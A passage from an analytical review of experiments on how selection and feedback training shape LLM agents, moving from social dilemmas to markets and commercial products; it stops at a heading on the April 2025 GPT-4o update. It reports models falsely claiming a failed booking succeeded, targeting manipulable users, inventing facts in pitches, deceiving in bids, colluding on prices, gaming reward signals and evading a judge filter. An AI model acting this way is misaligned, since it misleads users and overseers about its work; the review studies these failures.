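The collective share is a poor measure of cooperation because it counts instructions rather than behaviour. In the common-pool game with groups of four, raising the selection strength from 1 to 4 cut the share from 56% to 12%, but welfare rose from 91% to 94%. At strength 4, selection had led 87% of users to run Gemini with a selfish instruction, and Gemini's strategies preserved the stock well in small groups whichever instruction it received.

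Stronger selection produced more collective users in only one case, the collective-risk game with groups of four, and this increase also came from a shift between models. When selection strength rose from 1 to 4, GPT's share of users grew from 47% to 77%. The share of users with a collective GPT assistant doubled from 9% to 18%, which more than offset the loss of collective users of the other two models.

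Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection helped collective users in groups of four, because a small group is more likely to consist entirely of collective users, and such groups do well. The researchers ran only four games per generation, partly to preserve the luck of who meets whom, which they describe as the signal that selection between groups acts on. When they raised the number of games to 16, which averages out much of that luck, the collective share stayed at 40% in the public goods game and fell only from 56% to 54% in the common-pool game. The advantage of small groups must therefore come from average scores rather than lucky groupings.

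Two features of the games could produce this effect. An agent loses less by contributing to the public good in a small group, because a larger part of its contribution returns to it. Each agent in a group of four also responds to only three others, so one agent's choice can keep conditional cooperators cooperating, whereas a single contribution in a group of 64 hardly affects anyone's next move.

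### Proportional selection with contracts, mediators and repeated play

Cooperation did much better under selection when agents had ways to make it pay. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. They instructed every model to maximise its own points. The models played each game once without any help and then with four kinds of mechanism:

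- **Repetition:** the same agents keep playing, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
- **Reputation:** partners change every round, but agents see a record of what their new partner did before. A fuller version also covers the partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** agents propose and vote on a mediator, a published rule that acts for everyone who delegates to it. It can, for example, cooperate if all players delegate and defect otherwise.
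- **Contracts:** agents propose and vote on payments that depend on what each player does. The winning contract applies only if all players accept it.

Tewolde and colleagues first calculated average payoffs with all six models equally common. They then ran 1,000 steps of what they call replicator dynamics, in which models with higher payoffs became more common. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

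| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.321 | Not run |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.227 | Not run |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

They did not run selection with the reputation mechanism, because partners changed every round and so no model had a fixed payoff against another. Their finding that selection boosts cooperation therefore applies only to repetition, mediation and contracts.

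Selection changed how common each of the six models was, but it could not make any model more cooperative or introduce anything new. Without a mechanism, nearly all the models defected, apart from the older GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games. GPT-4o earned the least, so selection removed the main source of cooperation. With mediation, GPT-4o again earned the least, because it often failed to delegate. It sometimes identified delegation as the best choice in its reasoning but still picked an action at random to stay unpredictable. As GPT-4o became rarer, the remaining models met partners that delegated reliably.

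The mechanisms changed which behaviour scored well, and selection then spread that behaviour. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism allows cooperation among self-interested players, but they note that universal defection also remains stable, so a good outcome was not guaranteed. Their six models already cooperated fairly often when the mechanisms were available, which gave selection a favourable starting mix. A population made up almost entirely of unconditional defectors could have stayed that way.

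A stag hunt run as a check fits this explanation, since selection raised the average payoff from 3.67 to the maximum of 5 even with no mechanism.

These calculations used Boltzmann selection, an exponential version of proportional selection, with a strength of 0.1. Although this rule is mild, a model with a steady lead of 0.1 points increases its share relative to its rival's by a factor of about 22,000 over a thousand steps. Each combination of models played only three times, so some of the leads that decided which model survived may have been due to luck.

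The published scores also show how another rule would have treated the same models. In the public goods game with contracts, the average payoffs in the equal mix were:

| Qwen3-30B | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.78 | 1.64 | 1.61 | 1.50 | 1.26 | 0.85 |

Truncation selection that kept the top half would have removed GPT-5.2 in the first generation and kept Qwen. Under Boltzmann selection, as the weaker models became rare, GPT-5.2 rose to finish level with the best performer, while Qwen fell behind and died out in the run that Tewolde and colleagues plot. Qwen's early score had depended on partners that selection later removed. The margins of error are wide, so this example illustrates the selection rules rather than providing evidence about the models.

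Selection can also favour self-interest over a cooperative disposition. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, a 2025 paper on games in which agents play through programs that others can read, applied the replicator equation to three types of agent. All three were built on the model Kimi-K2 but had different prompts. In one of the paper's games, the Coin Game, the type told simply to maximise its payoff took over the population from almost any starting mix.

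### Voting on norms and punishing offenders

Two studies from 2025 let agents uphold norms more directly. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) simulated villagers who fish from a shared lake. Each villager chose how hard to fish, could punish another villager, and proposed and voted on a rule for the community. A run ended when the fish ran out, a villager starved or 50 rounds had passed.

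The votes produced recognisable norms. In one example with DeepSeek-R1, the villagers began with a policy of fishing at full effort. By round 10 they had cut the effort limit to 0.6, and by round 50 they had added penalties and support for poorer members. In an example with GPT-4o, the limit fell more slowly, reaching 0.6 by round 30.

Gupta and colleagues then removed the vote, the information about other villagers' success, or both:

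| What villagers had | Average survival, in rounds |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
| Information about others' success only | 17.6 |
| Voting only | 27.1 |
| Both | About 23 |

The last figure follows from the reported average of 20.98 across all four conditions. Voting clearly helped. Seeing who had done well helped little on its own and may have done harm when combined with voting, although the four-round difference is slightly less than twice its standard error. Villagers who began with selfish norms survived 38.2 rounds on average with voting alone. Gupta and colleagues suggest that information about success can make such groups unstable, because members imitate whoever has gained most in the short term.

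This experiment has no selection rule in the strict sense. The paper describes payoff-biased copying, but only its simpler rule-based agents copy better performers by the pairwise formula. The language-model villagers only saw everyone's effort and earnings in their prompts and drew their own conclusions, and no villager replaced another.

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, did use the pairwise rule, together with punishment. Eight agents running Llama 3 70B ate out in two groups of four and split the bill equally, which tempts each diner to order the expensive meal. Each agent followed one of four strategies:

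- Reluctant cooperators order the expensive meal until someone punishes them, and the cheap one from then on.
- Easy-going cooperators always order the cheap meal and never punish.
- Punishers order the cheap meal and punish those who don't.
- Moralists do the same but also punish anyone who fails to punish.

When the prompts did not state the costs of punishment, reluctant cooperators took over. When punishment cost the punisher 1 point and the offender 3 or 6, punishers and moralists displaced the reluctant cooperators. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues found this with both starting mixes they tried, but they ran only one ten-round simulation for each combination and call the results preliminary.

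The language model had little influence on these outcomes. It followed the assigned strategies without error, so the experiment was close to a conventional simulation with eight agents. The model contributed mainly when the costs were missing and it had to judge them itself.

### Why these studies do not compare the rules

The studies differ in almost everything else besides their selection rules, so comparing their results does not establish that truncation and proportional selection favour cooperation while pairwise imitation destroys it.

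| | Vallinder and Hughes | Willis and colleagues | Tewolde and colleagues | Warnakulasuriya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Top half survives | Pairwise, strength 1, scores from 0 to 1 | Boltzmann, strength 0.1 | Pairwise, strength 1, raw scores |
| Population | 12 agents | 512 users | Shares of six models | 8 agents |
| What agents know about others | Partner's last gift and those before it | Number of cooperators in the last round | Depends on the mechanism | Who ordered and punished what |
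| What a new agent receives | Survivors' strategies and scores, to rewrite | A peer's model and attitude, with a new program | No new agents | A peer's strategy |

The information available to agents could by itself explain the contrast between the two studies. Donors in Vallinder and Hughes's game can refuse to help a particular free rider, which Willis and colleagues' users cannot do. Theory predicts that cooperation will be hard to sustain in large anonymous groups under any of the selection rules.

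Two of the experiments used the same rule, pairwise imitation with its strength set to 1, but selection was stronger in Warnakulasuriya and colleagues' experiment than in Willis and colleagues'. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues applied the rule to raw scores, which a single punishment could lower by 6 points. A 5-point lead makes copying 99% likely under this rule, whereas the probability of copying never exceeded 73% among Willis and colleagues' users. Cooperation survived under the stronger selection, in a game that allowed agents to punish offenders.

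Models differ in how much they cooperate even without selection. In a donor game without gossip or generations, Zhu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat never cooperated, while GPT-4o Mini cooperated 36% of the time. The effect of extra information also varies between studies. A longer record of past behaviour helped cooperation in Vallinder and Hughes's populations. In Tewolde and colleagues' populations, cooperation was slightly lower with the fuller record, but the difference was within the margin of error.

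*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports an apparent conflict of this kind. In populations of 12, strategies from language models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma under a form of proportional selection in which one agent reproduces at a time. Their bias towards cooperation persisted, which the paper contrasts with Willis and colleagues' results. However, the two studies used different games as well as different selection rules. In repeated play between two agents, each can respond to a defection by defecting against only the defector.

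### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have changed the selection rule for language-model agents and kept everything else fixed. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) comes close, but it varies the rule only in a mathematical model, and its language-model agents did not evolve. The paper compares four standard strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma under the replicator equation and under pairwise imitation. Multiplying all the payoffs did not change the outcome under the replicator equation, but under pairwise imitation it strengthened selection until unconditional defectors had almost taken over. The replicator calculation assumes an infinite population and the imitation model a finite one, so the comparison changes population size as well as the selection rule.

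An easy first step would be to reuse existing scores. Once researchers know how every model or program performs against every other, they can apply truncation, proportional selection and pairwise imitation to the same payoffs and the same starting mix. Willis and colleagues' programs suit this well because they stay fixed and take little computation to rerun. This test would isolate the effect of the selection rule, but it would leave out the new strategies that agents write after reading old ones.

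In a full experiment, every selection rule would start from the same first generation, since small differences there may have determined the outcomes of the Claude runs. Each new agent would read the strategy, but not the score, of one parent chosen by the rule, so that the rule would not also change how much newcomers learn. The number of newcomers per generation would also be the same under every rule, because a mutation bias has more effect when more agents rewrite their strategies. In another set of populations, parents would be chosen at random to show the effect of rewriting without selection.

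Researchers would also need to match the strength of selection across rules, because otherwise a difference between truncation and imitation might only mean that one was faster. They could set each rule so that an agent with a typical lead gains the same share in one generation, then repeat the comparison at several strengths.

An experiment using an anonymous prisoner's dilemma would probably find no difference between the selection rules, because all of them should lead to defection. A bargaining game with the hawk-dove pattern would be more informative because truncation and mild proportional selection should lead to different outcomes there. The donor game would test whether the rule affects how often cooperation starts.

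Five runs per selection rule would be far too few. Cooperation grew in three of the five Claude runs (60%). To have an 80% chance of detecting a rule that lowered this rate to 30%, an experiment would need about 42 runs per rule. Vallinder and Hughes paid $10.21 per run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so testing three rules and a random control would have cost them about $1,700. Repeating every run with the rule announced in the prompt would double the cost, but it would help separate the effect of selection on the population from the effect of agents knowing how they will be judged.

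## Experiments in which a simulated market or audience selects agents

In the social dilemmas above, an agent's score depends on how other agents treat it. Commercial agents' scores more often depend on whether customers pay for their work or an audience prefers it. Several experiments simulate such customers and audiences, and most report that competition makes agents less accurate or less honest. Only some of these experiments involve selection among agents or outputs. In others, agents rewrite their own instructions, and no agent is removed or copied.

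### A market that removes bankrupt agents

The arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues comes closest to iterated deployment. Its agents received 100 units for every answer, right or wrong. To break even, an agent had to be right 80% of the time in the market that fined errors 500 units, and answer in 100 tokens or fewer in the market that charged one unit per token. An agent with average first-round performance lost about the same amount in both markets, 215 units per round under the fine and 209 under the token charge.

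Bankruptcy was the fixed threshold for elimination, and replacements got prompts derived from those of the five survivors with the highest profit per round. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts had information about how the market paid, and the agents got no feedback. The agents therefore could not deliberately adapt to the market, whereas Vallinder and Hughes's agents could, because they were told that only the top half would survive.

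The table gives averages over ten runs of 25 rounds for each version, including the neutral one, which removed and copied agents at random.

| | Errors fined | Tokens charged | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first round to last | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first round to last | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
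| Founding agents whose line survived, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of the final population from the leading line | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Final accuracy in both markets differed significantly from the neutral agents' 67%. Token use also differed significantly from the neutral agents' in the market that charged for tokens, but agents in the market that fined errors did not use significantly more tokens than neutral agents. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute only three of the markets' four changes in accuracy and token use to selection.

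The neutral runs are a better control for the market that charged for tokens than for the market that fined errors. The neutral runs and the token market both involved about 50 rewritten prompts per run, whereas the error market produced only 18 or 19. If rewriting itself pushes agents towards longer and more accurate working, the neutral runs probably overstate how much of that push occurred when errors were fined. The effect of rewriting could also depend on the prompt. An instruction to work silently may drift in a different direction when rewritten than an instruction to show every step, and the neutral runs would only reveal the effect for the kinds of prompt they contained.

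### Why charging for tokens destroyed accuracy

Accuracy fell in the second market, even though right answers were not penalised, because it is a correlated trait, one that changes through its link to the behaviour under selection, here token use. The model's separate reasoning mode was switched off, so it could work through a multiplication of five-digit numbers only by writing out the steps, which uses tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, average accuracy and average token use had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was 0.78 among the neutral agents, whose survival depended on neither trait, so selection did not create the link.

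The surviving prompts show how the change came about. By the last rounds, prompts in the market that charged for tokens included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those in the other market included "Double-check your calculations". Nobody had suggested either approach. In a different design, such as one that gave agents a calculator, an agent could be both brief and right, and the same charge for tokens might do little harm.

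Charging for tokens also left far fewer founders with descendants. In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs despite equal turnover. The fixed threshold helps to explain why the two markets differed. An agent performing at the final average earned about 70 units per round in the market where errors were costly, but still lost 60 in the market that charged for tokens. Most agents in the first market had become safe from bankruptcy, so selection had slowed, while agents in the second kept going bankrupt and being replaced by copies of the same few prompts.

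Replacing the worst tenth of the agents every round would have removed this difference in turnover, but it probably would not have changed the direction in which either population moved, because an agent's profit here does not depend on what the others do. Proportional selection would have needed some adjustment to start, because the average agent was making a loss. The two markets were designed to differ only in the scored quantity, so the opposite movements in accuracy are strong evidence about the effect of that quantity, but they are not evidence that this selection rule damages accuracy.

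### Keeping the messages that an audience prefers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, applied selection to a model's outputs instead of to whole agents. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or news stories, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o mini played all 20, working from short biographies of characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou instructed the writing models to stay faithful to the source material.

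In the first training method, rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou kept the message in each pair that the majority preferred, discarded the other, and trained the model to reproduce the kept messages and the reasoning that had led to them. This is truncation that keeps the top half of each pair. A weak pitch for one product survives if its only rival is weaker, even when it is worse than a discarded pitch for another product. Corrêa and colleagues' planning experiment used a fixed threshold, which did not involve comparing rivals.

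A short calculation shows what this kind of truncation can do in one round. Suppose a behaviour appears in a share x of messages and wins a fraction q of its contests against messages without it. Among the kept messages, its share is

x² + 2 × x × (1 − x) × q

Charged populist language appeared in 26.7% of Qwen's campaign speeches before training and 30.0% afterwards. If the model had reproduced the mix of speeches kept for training exactly, that rise would require only a modest audience preference, with populist speeches winning about 58% of their contests with other speeches.

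The second method, text feedback, used the same kept messages but also trained the model to predict what each of the 20 people thought of both messages. The table shows how often GPT-4o, as a checker, found each behaviour in messages about new products, candidates and stories.

| Percentage of messages | Qwen: before, kept messages, text feedback | Llama: before, kept messages, text feedback |
|---|---|---|
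| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9, 1.4, 1.3 | 2.3, 2.4, 2.6 |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.7, 30.0, 29.9 | 23.0, 24.5, 25.0 |
| Figures absent from the source, speeches | 5.7, 7.0, 7.2 | 5.1, 6.4, 6.4 |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts, posts | 1.6, 1.7, 1.9 | 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 |
| Figures absent from the source, posts | 1.7, 4.0, 4.8 | 7.8, 6.6, 5.5 |

The harmful behaviours became more common in 18 of the 20 comparisons with the untrained models. Both exceptions involved Llama's posts, which contained fewer unsupported figures after training. One pitch written after text feedback described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material.

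The relative increases sound larger than the absolute ones. For example, the 57% rise in Qwen's misrepresentation amounts to about five extra pitches in 1,024. El and Zou label unsupported figures as disinformation, but this check would wrongly flag a correct figure the model remembered and would miss a falsehood without a number.

The paper's summary also combines results from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama trained on kept messages and the deception figure comes from Llama trained with text feedback. In the election result, the gain in votes comes from Llama, while the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen. Only the social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation, come from a single model.

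### What the audience experiment can attribute to selection

Both training methods kept the same half of the messages, so comparing them does not test different selection rules. They differ in what else the model learned. Models trained with text feedback won slightly more of the direct contests, with average win rates of 50.2% to 51.6% in the three tasks. Harmful behaviour was more common with text feedback in six of the ten comparisons, less common in three and equally common in one.

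El and Zou compared the trained models with the same models before training. A neutral control, trained on a randomly chosen message from each pair, would have helped here as much as in the arithmetic market. Further training on a model's own writing can change its style even when nobody selects the better message, and Qwen's posts may show this effect. Choosing once between two messages can at most double the share of a rare behaviour, but posts with unsupported figures rose from about 17 in 1,024 to 41 under the first method and 49 under the second. With counts this small, chance could also explain the excess over double.

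When El and Zou replaced the simulated audience's biographies with simple profiles of age, sex, education, residence and income, harmful behaviour increased in 13 of 20 comparisons instead of 18. Populist language and misrepresentation still rose consistently, but unsafe encouragement fell slightly on average. Yet the trained models won by wider margins with the new audience in 10 of 12 comparisons, so a model could become more popular without becoming more harmful on these measures.

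In the one case that El and Zou tested with people, the participants also preferred the trained model's messages. In 925 judgements by 38 people, pitches from Llama trained with text feedback won 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% in simulation. The significance test treats the judgements as independent, although each person made about 24 of them and they covered only 49 products. The participants also had no chance to discover a false claim after buying. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might be better informed and punish fabrications. That would change what is being scored, and might change the result.

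El and Zou describe the outcome as a race to the bottom, but each model went through only one round of selection. More rounds could strengthen the trend or stop it. A speech that attacks the other party might win when most speeches are mild, but lose its appeal once every speech attacks. This would fit the hawk-dove pattern, in which the choice of selection rule can affect where a population ends up.

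### Repeated training on users' ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had a Llama-3-8B model talk to simulated users, who rated the conversations. The researchers trained the next version of the model on the ratings and repeated the cycle. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one task, the model could not complete a booking because its tool returned an error that the user did not see. Admitting the error tended to earn a bad rating, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

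Even when only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognise them from hints in the conversation and gave the other users appropriate advice. An average over all users could therefore look safe while a small group received dangerous answers.

Williams and colleagues mainly used KTO, a training method that makes well-rated outputs more likely and badly rated ones less likely. In preliminary experiments, they got similar results with a variant of expert iteration, in which a model trains on its own most successful outputs. They argue that manipulation should emerge with any training method because its root cause is imperfect feedback. Their comparison supports that view for these two methods, but it did not hold everything else fixed, as a test of selection rules would need to.

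They also tried using a language model as a judge to remove problematic conversations from the training data. An output then needed both a good rating and the judge's approval, which was in effect a second threshold. The filter helped in some tasks but sometimes led to subtler manipulation that the judge did not catch. A stricter selection rule cannot favour honest outputs over manipulative ones if neither the users nor the judge can tell them apart.

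Agents can learn to lie even if nothing rewards lying directly, as long as lying helps them earn some other reward. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that bargaining agents became less honest when researchers trained them only to maximise their own gains, even with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

### Agents that rewrite their own bids

Some studies use "evolving" to describe agents that revise themselves. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had pairs of agents compete for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its real costs and abilities. GPT-4o played the client and chose between the bidders based only on their statements. In one example, the client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. Neither bidder can honestly promise both, because one is within budget but needs 21 days, and the other is fast enough but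 charges at least $6,500.

After a session, the agent reflected on what had happened and rewrote its instructions once, whether it had won or lost. Nobody dropped unsuccessful agents or copied successful ones, so the experiment had no selection rule. The rewriting most closely resembles innovation in the earlier models, rather than copying.

Ying and colleagues tested six models. Averaged over the six, with no instruction about deception, the figures changed as follows:

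| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one false statement | 88% | 94% |
| Turns with a false statement | 48% | 63% |

The agents usually deceived even before any of them had revised itself, and revision made the deception denser. No honest bidder can satisfy the scenario, so another result was unlikely.

The growth in contracts won is harder to interpret. The figures before rewriting come from contests in which each bidder made a single proposal. The client was told to choose one of the two bidders, but the reported win rates for the two bidding positions add up to at most 12% in these contests, compared with 100% in longer debates. Part of the growth may therefore reflect a difference in how the contests ran or how the researchers recorded them. Even after rewriting, the agents won less often than the 50% that evenly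 matched bidders would average if every contest had a winner.

Ying and colleagues also steered some agents towards honesty and others towards deception while the agents rewrote their instructions. In nine new scenarios, the versions of Gemini and Qwen steered towards deception won every contract, while the version of Qwen steered towards honesty won 67%. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception transfers better to new situations. But the agents steered towards honesty did not always behave honestly. By the paper's count, the Gemini and Kimi versions in this group made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for unsteered versions.

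The claim that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy goes well beyond the evidence. Supporting it would require testing, over more than one revision, whether a few honest agents could spread in a population of deceivers. The result would also depend on how agents are scored. In this arena the client never found out that a winner had lied, so a false promise had no penalty. If clients could check the work and refuse repeat business, the same agents might learn a different strategy.

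### One prompt for two competitors

Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, studied price-setting. Two GPT-5.2 agents with the same additional instructions sold competing products in four simulated markets of 30 periods each. Another call to a language model then used the records to revise those instructions to try to raise the agents' combined profit. This happened three times.

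The revised instructions advised agents to keep a steady discount relative to the competitor and to "ratchet" prices upward when the competitor's rose. Total profit did not change significantly. By the third revision, however, agents' profits were significantly closer than at the start to what they would earn if a single firm set both prices (p = 0.03), and prices were steadier. This is suggestive evidence that prompt revision stabilises collusion, because there were only four markets and several comparisons.

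Agents in Tian's experiment charged more than the competitive price before the first revision, so the revisions did not create the high prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had already found that pricing agents quickly exceed competitive prices even when their prompts have not been optimised, and that small changes in wording affect how large the excess is.

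As with the bidders, no selection took place, because there was only one set of instructions at a time and each revision replaced the last. The scored quantity explains the direction of the changes better than any selection rule could. Both agents always had the same instructions and the reviser looked at their joint profit, so neither could gain by undercutting the other. Vega-Redondo's firms, by contrast, copied whichever firm earned the most and ended up with competitive prices. A proper comparison would require letting different prompts compete and copying the one whose agent earned more.

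### When sellers copy the popular listings

Imitation can also arise without an experimenter imposing it. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built markets from real data-collection tools, ten for Amazon and ten for Instagram. A language-model seller wrote each tool's description, and buyer agents chose a tool for each question using only the descriptions. In every round, sellers saw all the descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool. The sellers' only goal was to be chosen more often. No seller could go out of business, and none remembered earlier rounds.

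Sellers running on all five models added claims that their tools could not fulfil. Those running on Gemini 3.8 Flash ended with 4.7 claims per Amazon description that contradicted the evidence they had, compared with at most 0.8 for the other models. They also copied the wording of the most popular competitors. All five models had the same incentive and instructions, so the difference comes from how each model generates new variants, not from the scored quantity.

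Copying eventually made the sellers' descriptions look alike, and buyers then tended to pick tools by their position in a randomly ordered list. The share of Amazon questions that buyers could answer with their chosen tool fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% that a random choice would have achieved. Popularity was by then a poor guide to a tool's quality, so a seller that copied the most popular listing was mostly copying one that had been lucky. Buyers facing sellers that ran on the other four models kept their success rates, although the most capable tool often lost customers to other capable ones.

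### Changing the rule and changing the score

Few of these experiments varied how scores determine which agents continue. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) varied both the strength of selection and the quality of the score. Each "model" in its simulation is a collection of beliefs, and each belief has a test score and a separate true value to the world. A belief counts as deceptive if it scores well but does harm. Models reproduce by Boltzmann selection on their test results, and in the simplest version their offspring are exact copies.

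Raising the selection strength from 1 to 15 made populations settle much faster but barely changed the final share of deceptive beliefs, which was between 19% and 21%. Changing the correlation between test score and true value had a far larger effect. The deceptive share fell from 35% with no correlation to zero with perfect correlation. Eicher ran 50 simulations for each setting.

That result depends largely on the simulation's assumptions. A model's test score does not depend on the other models, so there is no stable mix for stronger selection to overshoot. The simulation also used only Boltzmann selection. It supports improving the test before adjusting selection strength where agents work alone, as in the arithmetic market. It is much weaker evidence about bidding or campaigning, where the value of a tactic can depend on how many competitors use it.

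Developers who use language models to search for better programs have varied the selection rule more directly. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), in which a model repeatedly alters existing programs, compared ways of choosing which program to alter. On a circle-packing problem, always choosing the best program gave fast early progress, but improvement soon stalled. Results kept improving with a weighted lottery based on each program's score and how many offspring it already had.

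*Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026) reports a similar comparison in which only the rule for choosing the parent changed. Always copying the best program led to 64.0% correct answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, compared with 66.7% for a rule that kept programs with complementary strengths. Each rule was run in only one search, so the gap could be due to chance. Both papers measure skill, so they do not show whether copying only the best would make agents more or less honest. But they give a reason to expect the rule to matter when improvement depends on variety, even if each program's score does not depend on the others. The second-best program today may contain an idea needed for the next improvement, and a rule that copies only the leader would not build on that program.

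## Observation of commercial systems: what decides which versions survive

In the experiments above, researchers chose how scores determined survival. Companies that sell AI systems seldom write down such a rule. They test candidate versions on a small share of their users, train on ratings, withdraw old versions, and track the customers they gain and lose. Each of these practices still makes some behaviours more common in later use, and each resembles one selection rule more than the others.

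| Practice | Basis of the score | Closest selection rule | Main difference from that rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing the candidate that does best in a live test | Users' behaviour over several days | Truncation with one survivor | Staff can reject the winner |
| Training on users' ratings | Reactions to single answers | Boltzmann selection | The developer mixes several scores and sets their weights |
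| Publishing the top variant on a leaderboard | Votes between pairs of answers | Copying the best, by rank | The losing variants can stay secret |
| Users and firms changing models | Experience, recommendations, popularity | Pairwise imitation | Many users never compare |
| Retiring old versions | Current usage | Truncation with a cut-off | The company can bring a version back |

A version usually goes through several of these practices. The most detailed public records come from Meta, which described 15 versions of one chat system, and from OpenAI, which had to explain an update it withdrew.

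### Releasing the winner of a live test

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to a new version or the current one and compares how the two groups behave. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used such tests for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight more by April 2025. Tests usually ran for a week, with 10% of traffic going to the new version and another 10% to the current one. Meta measured how regularly people used the characters (breadth) and how much use they made of them, counting only those who used them at all (depth).

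Seven of the eight later versions improved both measures, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. These maximums probably overstate the true effects a little, because each is the best of eight noisy results.

When a company releases whichever version did better in a test, either everyone gets the new version or nobody does, but noise in the test makes the selection rule less sharp than this suggests. If the test measures the difference between two versions with a standard error of one percentage point, a version that is truly one point better wins 84% of the time, and one that is truly one point worse still wins 16% of the time. The chance of release follows almost the same curve as pairwise imitation with a strength of 1.7 per point, and a larger test makes the curve steeper. Under pairwise imitation, however, each user decides separately, so the losing version keeps some users, whereas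 an A/B test moves all users to the winner even if it won by luck.

Meta could not train directly on engagement, so it used reward models instead. Training optimized version 12 too heavily for their scores. Version 12 beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons scored by the reward model for user traffic, but in only 43.7% of those scored by the reward model for internal test conversations. In the live test, engagement breadth rose by 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. Meta then decided to treat a win rate above 65% as a warning sign. None of the standard selection rules has such a limit, above which a higher score counts against a candidate.

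Other traits also changed between the first version and the fifteenth. The share of answers with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with emojis more than tripled, even after Meta had reduced it from a peak in versions 11 and 12. Some skills that mattered little to engagement declined. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of hard mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the general-purpose Llama model of the same size. On one of two coding tests, it scored 66.6%, compared with 86.0% for the Llama model.

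These look like correlated traits, but the record can't show that the live tests caused them. Between versions, staff also changed the training data, the instructions to annotators and the product itself. Image generation alone added 1.7% to breadth in version 9. Such changes are one reason writers disagree over whether loops like this count as breeding. A/B tests do establish how one version affects engagement, because they assign users at random. To learn how the release rule affects the versions, Meta would have needed a second line of characters with the same training and staff changes but a different release rule.

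One of Meta's side experiments comes closer, with a live comparison between keeping winners and weighting by margin. Nie and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point on the same data. One used online DPO, which learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The other used GRPO, described earlier, which scores each answer against its group. The GRPO model had 1.52% more breadth, which Nie and colleagues attribute to its use of all the scores. This was a single test, and it measured engagement instead of how the characters behaved.

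### Training on users' reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), another Meta project, researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user would add a "Love" reaction to an answer, and combined its score with rewards for helpfulness and safety. The paper reports that Love reactions rose by 28% in live A/B tests. If an answer is slightly more likely than another to earn a reaction, this kind of training makes the model slightly more likely to produce it, without the answer having to pass a cut-off.

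Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, said in 2026 that it produced a new version of its Composer model every five hours. For each version, it collected billions of tokens from users' sessions, turned the users' behaviour into rewards and adjusted the model's weights. At that pace, a product would go through about 1,750 versions in a year, whereas Meta released eight versions of its characters in about nine months.

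According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's post, the assistant's edits survived 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The model also learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. It sometimes issued broken tool calls, which escaped the penalty for a failed attempt, and it put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions. The habit of asking spread because of a gap in the scoring, although it might seem careful.

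The choice of signal also determines whose opinion counts. In a discussion summarised by ZenML, Cursor's team considered as signals whether users accept an edit, whether the code is still there later, and whether users switch to another model or leave altogether. The team was wary of thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons because they mostly reflect the kind of user who clicks them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

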